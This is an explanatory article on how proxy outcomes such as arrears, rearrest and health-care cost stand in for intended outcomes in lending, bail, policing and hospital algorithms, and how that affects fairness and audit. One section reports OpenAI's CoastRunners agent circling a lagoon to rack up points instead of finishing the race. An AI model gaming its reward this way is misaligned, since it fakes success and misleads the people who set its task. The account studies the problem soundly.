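# Proxy outcomes in algorithmic decisions: how they work and what they do to fairness, audit and accountability

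## What a proxy outcome is and how it enters a decision

Lenders, courts and police forces use statistical models to estimate how likely it is that a borrower will stop paying, a released defendant will be arrested again, or a street will have a burglary next week. These models learn from past cases with recorded results. Often the records don't include the outcome that matters to the decision, because nobody can observe it directly or soon enough. The model then predicts a recorded event or quantity instead, which is called a *proxy outcome*. The *intended outcome* is what the decision-maker wants to know or bring about. For example, a court wants to know how dangerous a defendant is to the public, but the only measure of this in its files is arrests.

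The substitution is easy to overlook because a model can predict the proxy very well, and people then talk as if it had predicted the real outcome. Comparisons of error rates between groups normally count errors against the proxy. An audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria, carried out by its owner or an outsider, and many audits also count errors against the proxy. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. It has to cover the choice of outcome as well as the decision itself.

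### One loan application, from past records to a decision

When a person asks a bank for a small personal loan, the score the bank uses depends on work that somebody did years earlier with other people's records.

In the United States, most of those records come from three national credit-reporting agencies, firms that collect payment data from lenders and sell reports on individuals. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), each agency then held records on perhaps 1.5 billion accounts belonging to about 225 million people. A model builder typically takes the records of a sample of people at two dates, 18 to 24 months apart. The earlier records supply the inputs, such as how much of their credit limit people were using and how often they had recently applied for more credit. The *label*, the value of the proxy outcome attached to each past case,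 comes from what happened between the two dates. According to its *Lender FAQs*, VantageScore, a joint venture of the three agencies, built version 4.0 of its score by taking 45 million anonymised files from 2014 to 2016 and checking which borrowers defaulted within 24 months.

*Label choice* is the decision about which recorded outcome a model will predict, and people make it before any model exists. Credit scorers, for example, sort past accounts into "goods" and "bads", and they have to define the line between them. VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* gives the usual definition for scores built on credit-bureau files: a bad is a person who falls 90 days or more behind on any obligation in the 24 months after the score. But a VantageScore analysis tool also tracks accounts that are 30, 60 or 120 days late, over windows of 6, 12 or 24 months. A borrower who reached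 60 days late in the eighth month and then caught up is a bad under a 60-day rule with a 12-month window, but she would be a good if the threshold were 90 days or the window were six months. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, notes in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examination manual whose text dates from 2007, that banks define bads differently.

Once the cases are labeled, the builder looks for the inputs that best separate goods from bads. The Federal Reserve describes the standard method, logistic regression, which sets the logarithm of the odds (goods against bads) equal to a weighted sum of the inputs. A traditional rule of thumb is that the sample should include at least 1,500 bads. A typical finished model uses eight to fifteen inputs, assigns points to each input's value and adds them up. The total is a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely the proxy outcome is. A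 higher credit score means lower risk. On the most common US scale, from 300 to 850, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, and less than 1 percent among people scoring 760 or above.

When someone applies for a loan, the bank obtains a score from their current credit record and compares it with a cut-off, the lowest score at which it lends. If the score is 640 and the cut-off is 660, the bank declines. A competitor with a cut-off of 620 would approve the same person. The FDIC chapter explains that management sets the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses, and some banks have an employee review applicants with middling scores. The model therefore ranks applicants, and a business judgement determines who gets a loan.

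Four symbols are enough to describe all this. X stands for the inputs available when the decision falls due, D for the decision, Y* for the intended outcome and Y for the proxy outcome. By convention Y = 1 marks the unwelcome event, here serious arrears. The risk for a person with inputs X is then

R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X),

the probability of the recorded event given the inputs. The model produces an estimate of R(X), and the bank lends when that estimate is no higher than a threshold t. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the same threshold form for decisions of many kinds. In a bail or child-protection case, a risk above t prompts detention or an investigation instead of a refusal.

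The bank wants to know P(Y* = 1 | X), where Y* = 1 means that the applicant is unable or unwilling to repay, but the formula gives it P(Y = 1 | X). Y and Y* can differ in either direction. A borrower who meets every instalment by falling behind on the rent has a clean record on a loan she could not afford. Another, with plenty of money, withholds payment over a disputed bill and is recorded as a bad. Fair4All Finance's *RM04 Credit Risk Lending Policy* (2024) summarises UK rules as requiring lenders to assess both credit risk, the lender's chance of a loss, and affordability, whether repayment would push the customer into difficulty. In US law, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates "creditworthiness mechanically". This definition uses Y*, while VantageScore's 90-day rule uses Y, and the same product has to meet both.

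### Credit, bail and policing side by side

The pattern recurs in criminal justice, with different records.

| Case | Decision (D) | Intended outcome (Y*) | Proxy outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Lend or decline | Ability and willingness to repay | Recorded arrears |
| Bail | Release or detain before trial | Flight and danger to the public | Missed court dates and rearrest |
| Policing | Where to send patrols | Crime | Recorded crime |

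The distance between the last two columns depends on whose intention counts. Arrears cost a lender money, so Y is close to Y* for a lender that cares only about losses. Y is further from Y* for a regulator who worries about over-indebted households.

The Public Safety Assessment, a tool widely used in bail cases, predicts failure to appear in court and new criminal activity. A defendant may miss a hearing because he has left the state or because he mixed up the date. Nobody can observe all criminal activity, so designers have measured danger by rearrests, or by rearrests that ended in conviction (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022, *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*). A predictive policing model may score places instead of people, and its data omit any offence that no one reports and no officer sees.

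### A proxy outcome is not a proxy attribute

Much of the literature on discrimination uses "proxy" differently, to mean an input that stands in for a protected trait. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending". Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a model without access to race can still recover much of it from the zip code. Zip code is a *proxy attribute*, an input in X that stands in for a trait the lender may not use. Rearrest, when used as a substitute for danger, is a proxy outcome because it takes the place of Y*, which the court would use if it could.

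Tschantz treats proxy outcomes as a separate concern from proxies for a protected class. In his example, a parole board's actuary has data on reconviction but none on actual reoffending. He grants that one could call this "proxying", but sets it aside. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) likewise uses "proxy" for correlates of a protected class and does not require that any target be hard to observe. Confusing the two leads people to the wrong repair, because deleting the postcode does not fix a badly chosen outcome, and the postcode can still reveal race after a better outcome is chosen.

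They can, however, make each other worse. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this by deliberately corrupting the training data in seven datasets. They introduced *label bias*, a systematic gap between the recorded and the true outcome, by flipping favourable labels to unfavourable only for the disadvantaged group. They also varied how strongly the inputs indicated group membership, and removed members of the group from the sample. Then they tested the models on uncorrupted data. Label bias combined with strong proxy attributes did far more harm than underrepresentation of the group, probably because a model can reproduce a bias against a group only if something in X indicates who belongs to it.

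### Base rate, calibration and false positive rate

Discussions of whether a score is fair use a few quantities that are easiest to see in counts. In this invented example, a lender has records for two groups of 100 past borrowers and a model that rated each borrower high or low risk.

| Group | Rating | People | Fell 90 days behind (Y = 1) | Did not (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 20 | 12 | 8 |
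| A | Low | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| B | High | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B | Low | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The *base rate* is how common the outcome is in a group: 28 percent in A (12 + 16 out of 100) and 40 percent in B. *Calibration* means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. This model passes. Of those with a high rating, 12 of 20 in A and 30 of 50 in B fell behind, which is 60 percent both times, and the low rating corresponds to 20 percent in both groups. (Credit analysts also use "calibration" for the step of converting scores into default rates.)

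The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model rated high risk. It is 8 of 72, or 11 percent, in group A and 20 of 60, or 33 percent, in group B. A borrower who kept up with payments was therefore three times as likely to be rated high risk in group B as in group A, although the rating meant the same thing in both groups. The rates differ because four in ten people rated high risk keep up their payments in both groups, and group B has many more people with that rating. People have long disagreed about which of these quantities a lender or a court should equalise.

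All of them count Y. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) observes that people would ideally count errors against the decision that is right from a social perspective, but in practice they approximate it. Here the approximation is the lender's arrears file. A borrower who fell behind because of a billing dispute is in the Y = 1 column, and she can't be identified from the table.

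### Where the gap comes from

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what its designers want it to capture. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies this concept from psychological testing to algorithms. A model that identifies inaccurate welfare claims almost perfectly still has poor construct validity as a fraud detector, because honest mistakes also make claims inaccurate.

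*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram, which shows which quantities affect which others, to explain how a proxy outcome (Y) can differ from the intended outcome (Y*). Besides X, D, Y* and Y, the diagram includes Z, the context that a human decision-maker sees and the model does not, such as what a caller told a social worker on the phone. X and Z both affect the human's decision, but only X affects the algorithm's prediction, and D combines that decision and prediction. D affects both Y* and Y, since a decision can change what happens next. The diagram links Y* and Y through what the paper calls a measurement model, an assumption about how the recorded event reflects the unrecorded one. Everyone who trains a model on a proxy outcome makes such an assumption, usually without writing it down, and most often the assumption is that Y and Y* are identical.

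The diagram shows five sources of bias. Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y and Y*. An intervention effect is a change in the outcome caused by the decision itself. Selective labels arise when outcomes are recorded only for people who received a certain decision, such as approved borrowers. Selection bias arises when past decisions depended on X or Z, so that some kinds of people are scarce among the recorded cases. Confounding occurs when something outside the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, a judge may release a defendant after seeing his reliable brother in the courtroom, and the brother may later drive him to his hearing. Only measurement error can arise when the decision has no bearing on the outcome, as in estimating the nutritional content of a meal. In lending, bail and policing, the decision does bear on the outcome, so the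 other four sources can arise too.

For someone who has to repair a system, a slightly different grouping is handier. Measurement error covers two problems with different remedies, while selective labels, selection bias and confounding all cause trouble at the same point, when an analyst tries to fill in outcomes that nobody recorded. That leaves four faults:

- The wrong outcome chosen: the records are accurate, but they measure something other than what the decision is about, as when a health-care programme predicts cost in place of need.
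- The outcome missing for some: a declined applicant never gets the chance to repay or default.
- The outcome recorded unevenly: the same conduct leaves a record more often in one group or neighbourhood than in another.
- The outcome changed by the decision: help, supervision or a patrol alters the event that the model was supposed to forecast.

A single label can have all four problems, as rearrest does. It is one of several ways to define danger, exists only for defendants whom a judge released, depends on where the police are, and may become rarer when release comes with supervision. If an agency then retrains its model on records that the model's output helped to shape, it creates a *feedback loop*, and an error in one round can carry over into the next.

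The faults also differ in how far data can correct them. Zhang and Coston (2026) explain in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that, under suitable conditions, an analyst can deal with outcomes that the decision changed by training only on people who received the decision of interest. No comparable filter exists for a poorly chosen outcome. Guerdan and colleagues point out that nobody can learn a measurement model from data in which Y* never appears. Anyone who assumes a measurement model has to defend it with indirect evidence, such as whether a model trained on one proxy also predicts other plausible proxies, and how wrong the assumption could be before the conclusions change.

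## Why games have a score and social decisions do not

In a board game, a learning program can observe the intended outcome every time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, then count what each side holds at the end. The higher total wins by definition, so the proxy outcome Y and the intended outcome Y* are the same.

Go is also convenient to learn because every game produces a result and a computer can finish one in seconds. The program can return to any position, try a move it passed over and see how that game ends. Both players want to win, so nobody has to argue about what the program should aim for. None of this holds when a bank considers a loan, a judge considers release or a police commander plans a patrol.

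### What a loan, a release decision and a patrol lack

Lenders can count arrears and courts can count rearrests as exactly as Go players count points, but neither count is the intended outcome. Even a perfect record of crime would be the wrong result to learn from when assigning police patrols. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that an accurate forecast of crime may only help officers see more crimes and make more arrests. To reduce crime, police need to know how much a patrol deters it, which they can learn only by experiment.

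Feedback is also slow, and some of it never arrives. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers have to wait years to find out how a loan turned out. By then the economy may have changed, whereas the rules of Go are the same in training and in play. The paper quotes a warning from Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, that its models may not predict loan performance accurately in adverse economic conditions. A court may wait months for a released defendant's trial date. Police hear quickly about a burglary that the householder reports, but never about an assault that the victim keeps quiet.

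Being unable to replay a decision is a bigger problem than the delay. A bank can't both lend to a person and turn her down, and once a judge has detained a defendant, nobody will learn what he would have done if free. Wang and colleagues describe a model of hospital readmission that rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care more often, and the better care kept them from coming back. With unlimited replay, the program could have discovered the mistake by sending the same patients to an ordinary ward, but hospitals can't replay a patient's care.

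The nearest substitute is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. A trial compares the averages of two groups, so it doesn't show what the other decision would have done for a particular person. Trials also take time. In one example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a six-year trial at Georgia State University showed that data-driven student advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

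Jon Kleinberg and co-authors argue that many policy problems don't need replay because they are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues discuss this argument and found no real cases like this among the applications they analysed. A loan, for example, doesn't fit the comparison because a higher interest rate makes repayment harder.

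Finally, social decisions often lack an agreed goal. A police force may want to write as many speeding tickets as possible while the public wants safer roads. A judge has to weigh public safety against the liberty of someone who has not been convicted. Even an agency that seems to have one goal may have several. The textbook chapter cites a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang of how US housing authorities decide who gets help with rent. The authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens, although relieving such burdens seems to be the basic point of the policy. They may have done this intentionally, but they rarely discussed the reasons in their deliberations.

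### Are proxies unavoidable?

People who build these systems can argue that they have to use proxies. A model learns from past cases, so each case needs a recorded value of whatever the model is to predict. The intended outcome has no recorded value because it is hidden, late, costly to observe, disputed or made up of several goals.

The first premise is hard to deny. A builder could instead train the model to copy the decisions of experienced judges or loan officers, but those decisions would then be the label, and they are also a stand-in for the right answer.

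The second premise groups five reasons of very different strength. Lateness is a weak reason because the outcome does eventually exist, and a lender that uses a 24-month window could check it against the full history of its older loans. Cost is a matter of budget. Disagreement is a stronger reason, because no measurement can settle what a court ought to care about, and whoever picks the target takes a side. When there are several goals, a builder can combine them into one target, for example by taking a weighted sum of a college applicant's expected grades, leadership and financial need. According to the textbook chapter, this is the most common approach, but it quickly becomes unwieldy and the weights rarely get much debate.

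Some outcomes are truly hidden, and undetected crime is the best example. If a defendant commits a robbery that nobody connects to him, his file looks the same as the file of a defendant who stayed at home. Victim surveys can help estimate how much crime goes unreported in a city, but they can't correct the label on his case. Anyone who wants to predict individual offending from records has to use a proxy, however much money is available.

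Unlike crime, need for health care can be measured directly. Even if it is absent from a hospital's billing data, a nurse could examine patients and record how ill they are. Examining everyone would be expensive, but examining a random sample of a few thousand would cost far less, and it would put Y* into the data for those people, so an analyst could estimate how the proxy departs from it. When a proxy is used for illness, the reason is that nobody paid for the examinations. According to the textbook chapter, most decision-makers settle on a "target of convenience", one for which data are easy to get. The argument from necessity therefore justifies some proxy for crime, but it doesn't justify any particular proxy for illness.

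The argument also assumes that someone must predict an outcome. An agency could write rules by deliberation, as housing authorities do, without choosing an outcome to predict. Wang and colleagues argue that decisions about individuals based on machine-learned predictions of their future should be presumed illegitimate unless developers show otherwise. (Their category includes bail scores but excludes most predictive policing, which ranks places.) One of their reasons concerns proxies. Social scientists often use imperfect proxies, but mostly to describe groups, where a mismatch matters less than when someone's release depends on it.

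Giving up algorithmic prediction doesn't make the hidden outcome observable, though. A judge without a risk score still has to guess at danger from arrests, charges and demeanour. Her standard is harder to inspect because she never has to write down what she is guessing at. The objection by Wang and colleagues is stronger on the burden of proof, since a developer who claims high accuracy has usually measured it against the proxy.

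### Goodhart's law and selecting on a noisy measure

A proxy that works well in old records may stop working when people start to use it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. In an account reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. Most people now know the law in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn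 Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a related claim by the psychologist Donald Campbell. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's remark was about a measure that stops being informative, and Campbell added that the work being measured also suffers. Suppose a city judges its police by the share of recorded crimes they solve. Officers can raise that share by declining to record the hard cases. The city then has a misleading figure, and victims whose complaints go unrecorded get no investigation.

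Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which the link between a goal and its proxy can fail:

- **Regressional:** Picking the highest values of a proxy also picks the cases where the error happens to be large. The streets with the most recorded burglaries last year include some that simply had a bad year.
- **Extremal:** A relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
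- **Causal:** The decision-maker's own action breaks the link. If a court starts sending reminders, fewer defendants miss their hearings, but those who intend to flee are no less likely to do so.
- **Adversarial:** Other people act on the measure for their own ends. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Goodhart himself, with a co-author, has modelled the version that worries lenders, in which applicants alter their data to suit a published scoring formula (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*).

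The regressional effect needs no bad faith and no change in anyone's behaviour, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that it can't be avoided. How much harm it does depends on the errors. Take an outcome measured as an amount, such as need for care, and write the record as

Y = Y* + e,

where e is an error unrelated to Y*. Suppose Y and Y* have a correlation of 0.9, which would count as an excellent proxy in most social data.

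If need and error both follow the normal bell curve, the result is mild. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formula for this case. Among people with very high scores, expected need is the score multiplied by Var(Y*) / (Var(Y*) + Var(e)), where Y* is need, e is error and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the correlation between score and need is 0.9, that fraction is 0.81. A patient who scores 3 units above average would therefore be expected to be about 2.4 units above average in need, and the other 0.6 is error. The score exaggerates need, but a higher score still means greater need, so a programme with few places does well to take the patients with the highest scores.

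If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that a few of them are enormous, the top of the list fills up with the people who have those errors, whatever their need. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a rough limit for such cases. If the correlation is r, selecting a share of people smaller than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is nearly half of the list at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

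These limits don't apply directly to every proxy. A yes-or-no label such as rearrest can't be wrong by an enormous amount, so the warning applies more naturally to quantities such as spending. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that researchers still need to find out how common heavy tails are in real applications. The calculation does show that a high overall correlation is poor evidence for a programme that acts only on the people at the top of the list, because the correlation describes everyone on it.

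### The boat that did not finish the race

Even in a game, the score can be a poor proxy for what developers want. OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for points. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The developers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles to hit them. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

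The program had succeeded at the task it was given. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets made circling the optimal behaviour. The in-game score was a proxy for the intended outcome, finishing the race, just as arrests are a proxy for danger. Winning at Go is also only a proxy for anyone who wants something else from the program. For example, a program that beats everyone would be a poor tutor for a beginner if it had learned only to win.

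A mathematical result suggests that careful design can't fully remove the risk of a program raising its score while doing worse at its intended task. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* examines pairs of reward functions, the rules that assign a program its points, to find when raising the score on one never lowers the score on the other. If the program can choose any possible behaviour, including behaviour that involves chance, this holds only when the two functions rank all behaviour identically or one of them gives all behaviour the same score. Other such pairs exist when the choice of behaviours is limited.

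The objection shows that games are not immune, but it does less to weaken the comparison with loans and bail, because the game's developers could see what had gone wrong. Anyone who watched the boat could tell that it wasn't racing, and the team could change the reward and run the game again. OpenAI suggested having the program imitate human players, or having people evaluate a small number of its attempts. Both remedies need a person who can recognise a finished race. No one can observe a defendant's undetected crimes in this way. A patient's health is closer to the boat race, because a nurse can examine the patient.

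### Nguyen on scores in games and institutions

According to Publishers Weekly, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Score* (2026) that keeping score encourages creativity in games but leads to rigid policies and distorts values in institutions. One reason for the difference is that a player adopts the aim of winning for an evening and drops it when the game is over, while a person who needs a mortgage can't stop caring about her credit score.

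Nguyen calls this distortion value capture. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes how people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and come to reason mainly with that version. His first example is two friends of a relative, who wore step counters on a European holiday. They skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to put steps first. He objects that people who are captured in this way take their values "off the rack" instead of working out for themselves what they care about.

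This failure differs from the one Goodhart described. A central banker whose target stops working still wants low inflation and will notice that something is wrong, but someone who has come to care about steps for their own sake won't mind if more steps stop meaning better health. If a court came to define safety as low rearrest, nobody there would look for the gap between Y and Y*. However, Nguyen's case rests largely on examples of this sort, and a holiday anecdote is weak evidence about how judges or loan officers think after years of working with a score.

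Unlike hikers and holidaymakers, institutions also use numbers to share information with people who lack first-hand knowledge. *Goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay that connects Nguyen's work to Goodhart's, gives the example of school grades. A teacher's full knowledge of a student stays in the classroom, but people who have never met the student can add up the grades and act on them. A bank can likewise use a credit score to assess an applicant it knows nothing else about. On how to stop playing somebody else's game, Nguyen says, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here." The board-game writer W. Eric Martin (2026) quotes this answer in a review of *The Score*, where he criticises Nguyen for often conflating games with other things.

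The textbook chapter partly answers Nguyen, although it wasn't written as a reply. To train a model, an agency has to state what it wants to predict, which outsiders can then read and dispute. The housing authorities never had to state a target. If they had written one down, tenants with heavy rent burdens could have asked why it favoured veterans.

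## Choosing which outcome to predict

Organisations usually choose a target in stages. A hospital wants to help its sickest patients, or a college wants to find struggling students, and some months later a data scientist is training a model to predict one column of a table. Whoever chooses that column decides what the model will learn, often while still finding out what data exist.

### From an aim to a column of data

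For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Samir Passi and Solon Barocas observed a data science team at a company that sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a loan but had poor credit. The company asked for better "leads", as the trade calls such people, but the data had no column for how good a lead was. The team repeatedly restated the task as it learned which data it could get and which outcomes a model could predict, and eventually used credit scores to measure quality. People rarely raised ethical questions openly during this work, although the choice affects who hears from a dealer. Ranking people by how much they needed a car to get to work would have produced a different list.

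Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for the same process in other fields. They interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. Each described a past project and then worked through an invented one, choosing an outcome to stand for a patient's "medical acuity" or for a student being "academically at-risk". Partway through, the interviewer showed them how well models could predict each candidate outcome. The interviewees mostly began with data collected for another purpose and looked in it for something that could stand for the concept, whereas a textbook on measurement would have them define the concept, design a test for it and then collect data. Bricolage is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.

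They weighed validity (whether the outcome captures the concept), predictive performance, simplicity, the resources required, and portability (how easily the definition carries over to another site). Several tolerated doubtful validity if the stakes seemed low or if they could compensate elsewhere, for instance by changing the user interface. Predictive performance was more often a hard requirement. One interviewee used an AU-ROC of 0.7 as the threshold for continuing a project. AU-ROC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues think performance is treated more strictly because it comes as a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

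Like the error rates described earlier, AU-ROC measures how well a model predicts the proxy. Such a cut-off therefore favours whichever proxy is easiest to predict, which may be for reasons that have nothing to do with the intended outcome Y*. One interviewee wanted to predict health complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. It proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already among the inputs. The model did better, but perhaps only because the inputs and the outcome were partly the same thing. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more if the model were for use in a clinic.

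Guerdan and colleagues call this swapping, and they classify what the car-loan team did the same way. Interviewees also copied targets from earlier projects. One suggested that a university admissions model predict whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that threshold. Others built a target from several columns, such as a measure of "academic work ethic" defined as the gap between a student's grades and the grades expected from their test scores. A data scientist working on animal health went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet to define a disease, and stopped when perhaps one case in ten was still mislabeled.

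The need to explain a target to colleagues also limited the choice. One interviewee had combined several signals into a measure of student "engagement" that was probably more valid than any one signal. Engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their belief that a new feature was working, so the interviewee went back to a single outcome that these colleagues regarded as hard data.

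Only one of the fifteen interviewees described abandoning a project over a flaw in the target. The model was supposed to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, while the clinic would apply the model to everyone. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, which the interviewee found by asking how the patients had got into the data.

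The researchers interviewed only fifteen people, recruited through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. None of the fifteen worked in lending, bail or policing. The interviews do help explain how a sensible team could end up with a poor proxy without anybody deciding to use one.

### The hospital programme that predicted cost

The best-documented example comes from health care. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so they use algorithms to find candidates. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a widely used commercial algorithm at one large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Their sample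 contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the patients' medical records.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit.

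Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score was calibrated for the outcome it predicted. But at the 97th-percentile cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The number of diagnoses depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor, but the researchers also compared clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, and worse results for kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

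Both findings can be true because Black patients at the hospital received less care than equally sick white patients. Their care cost about $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All of these patients had insurance, but insured people may still struggle to get time off work or transport to an appointment, and doctors may treat Black and white patients differently. Whatever the causes, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to cost the same and so get the same score.

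The spending records were accurate. The mistake was to treat spending as a measure of need, so leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent it. A model that predicted cost perfectly would have had the same problem.

The researchers ran a simulation on the commercial scores to estimate how many places were at stake. They took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the group automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

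### One set of records, three labels

The swapping exercise measures the gap in health, but a hospital couldn't install it as an algorithm. In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and his co-authors tested the effect of different labels by training three new models on the same inputs. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then applied each model to patients who were not in its training data and examined the 3 percent with the highest predicted risk.

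| Label the model learned | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A group chosen at random would account for about 3 percent of each total, so all three models did fairly well at finding patients with any of the three problems. But the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high when the model was trained to predict chronic conditions as when it was trained to predict cost. An analyst who looked only at predictive performance might have missed this difference.

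The figure of 26.7 percent is a better guide than 46.5 percent to what a hospital could gain by changing the label, because a trained model achieved it on new patients, whereas the simulation used the patients' actual conditions to make each swap. The 26.7 percent is up from 14.1 percent under the researchers' own cost model, while the 46.5 percent is up from 17.7 percent under the commercial one.

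With chronic conditions rather than cost as the label, the top group accounted for about 40 percent more of the illness but about a quarter less of the spending. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the programme is for.

### The case for predicting cost

The people who chose cost had several reasons. Health systems run these programmes partly to save money, and they can't save on a patient who incurs no extra costs. Cost is also available in the same unit for every insured patient, while a count of chronic conditions weights mild asthma and advanced heart failure equally. Hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had already built similar tools around cost. In Guerdan and colleagues' terms, cost is simple, portable and cheap to obtain, and it has plenty of precedent.

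Saving money is a weaker reason to predict total cost than it first appears. A programme saves money by preventing expensive events, such as an emergency admission for uncontrolled diabetes. It saves little on a patient whose costs come from a scheduled transplant, even if the bill is large. A manager who cared only about the budget would therefore prefer avoidable cost as the label, and in the experiment that change alone raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 percent. Predicting how much the programme would help each patient would be better still, if a trial had supplied the data.

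The defence also depends on the hospital wanting what the label measures. If the hospital presents the programme as extra help for its sickest patients, the savings argument can't justify passing over a sicker patient for one whose care costs more.

### What the manufacturer and regulators did

Obermeyer and his co-authors took their results to the manufacturer before publication. It repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. Together they then developed a new version of the algorithm that combined a prediction of cost with a prediction of health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. That figure measures only the bias in the number of chronic conditions, which was closely related to what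 the new version had learned to predict. It doesn't show that the new version chose the patients who would benefit most.

The 2019 paper didn't name the product, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, asking it to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Optum replied publicly that the model predicted cost well, as intended, and was only one of several things a health system should consider. The reply was correct about the model, but it didn't explain why hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

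In 2024, the US health department issued a rule that prohibited many health-care providers and insurers from discriminating through decision-support tools. The rule also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that used race, sex or certain other protected traits as inputs. Such a search would not have identified the hospital's algorithm, because race was not among its inputs, but the general prohibition could still have applied to it.

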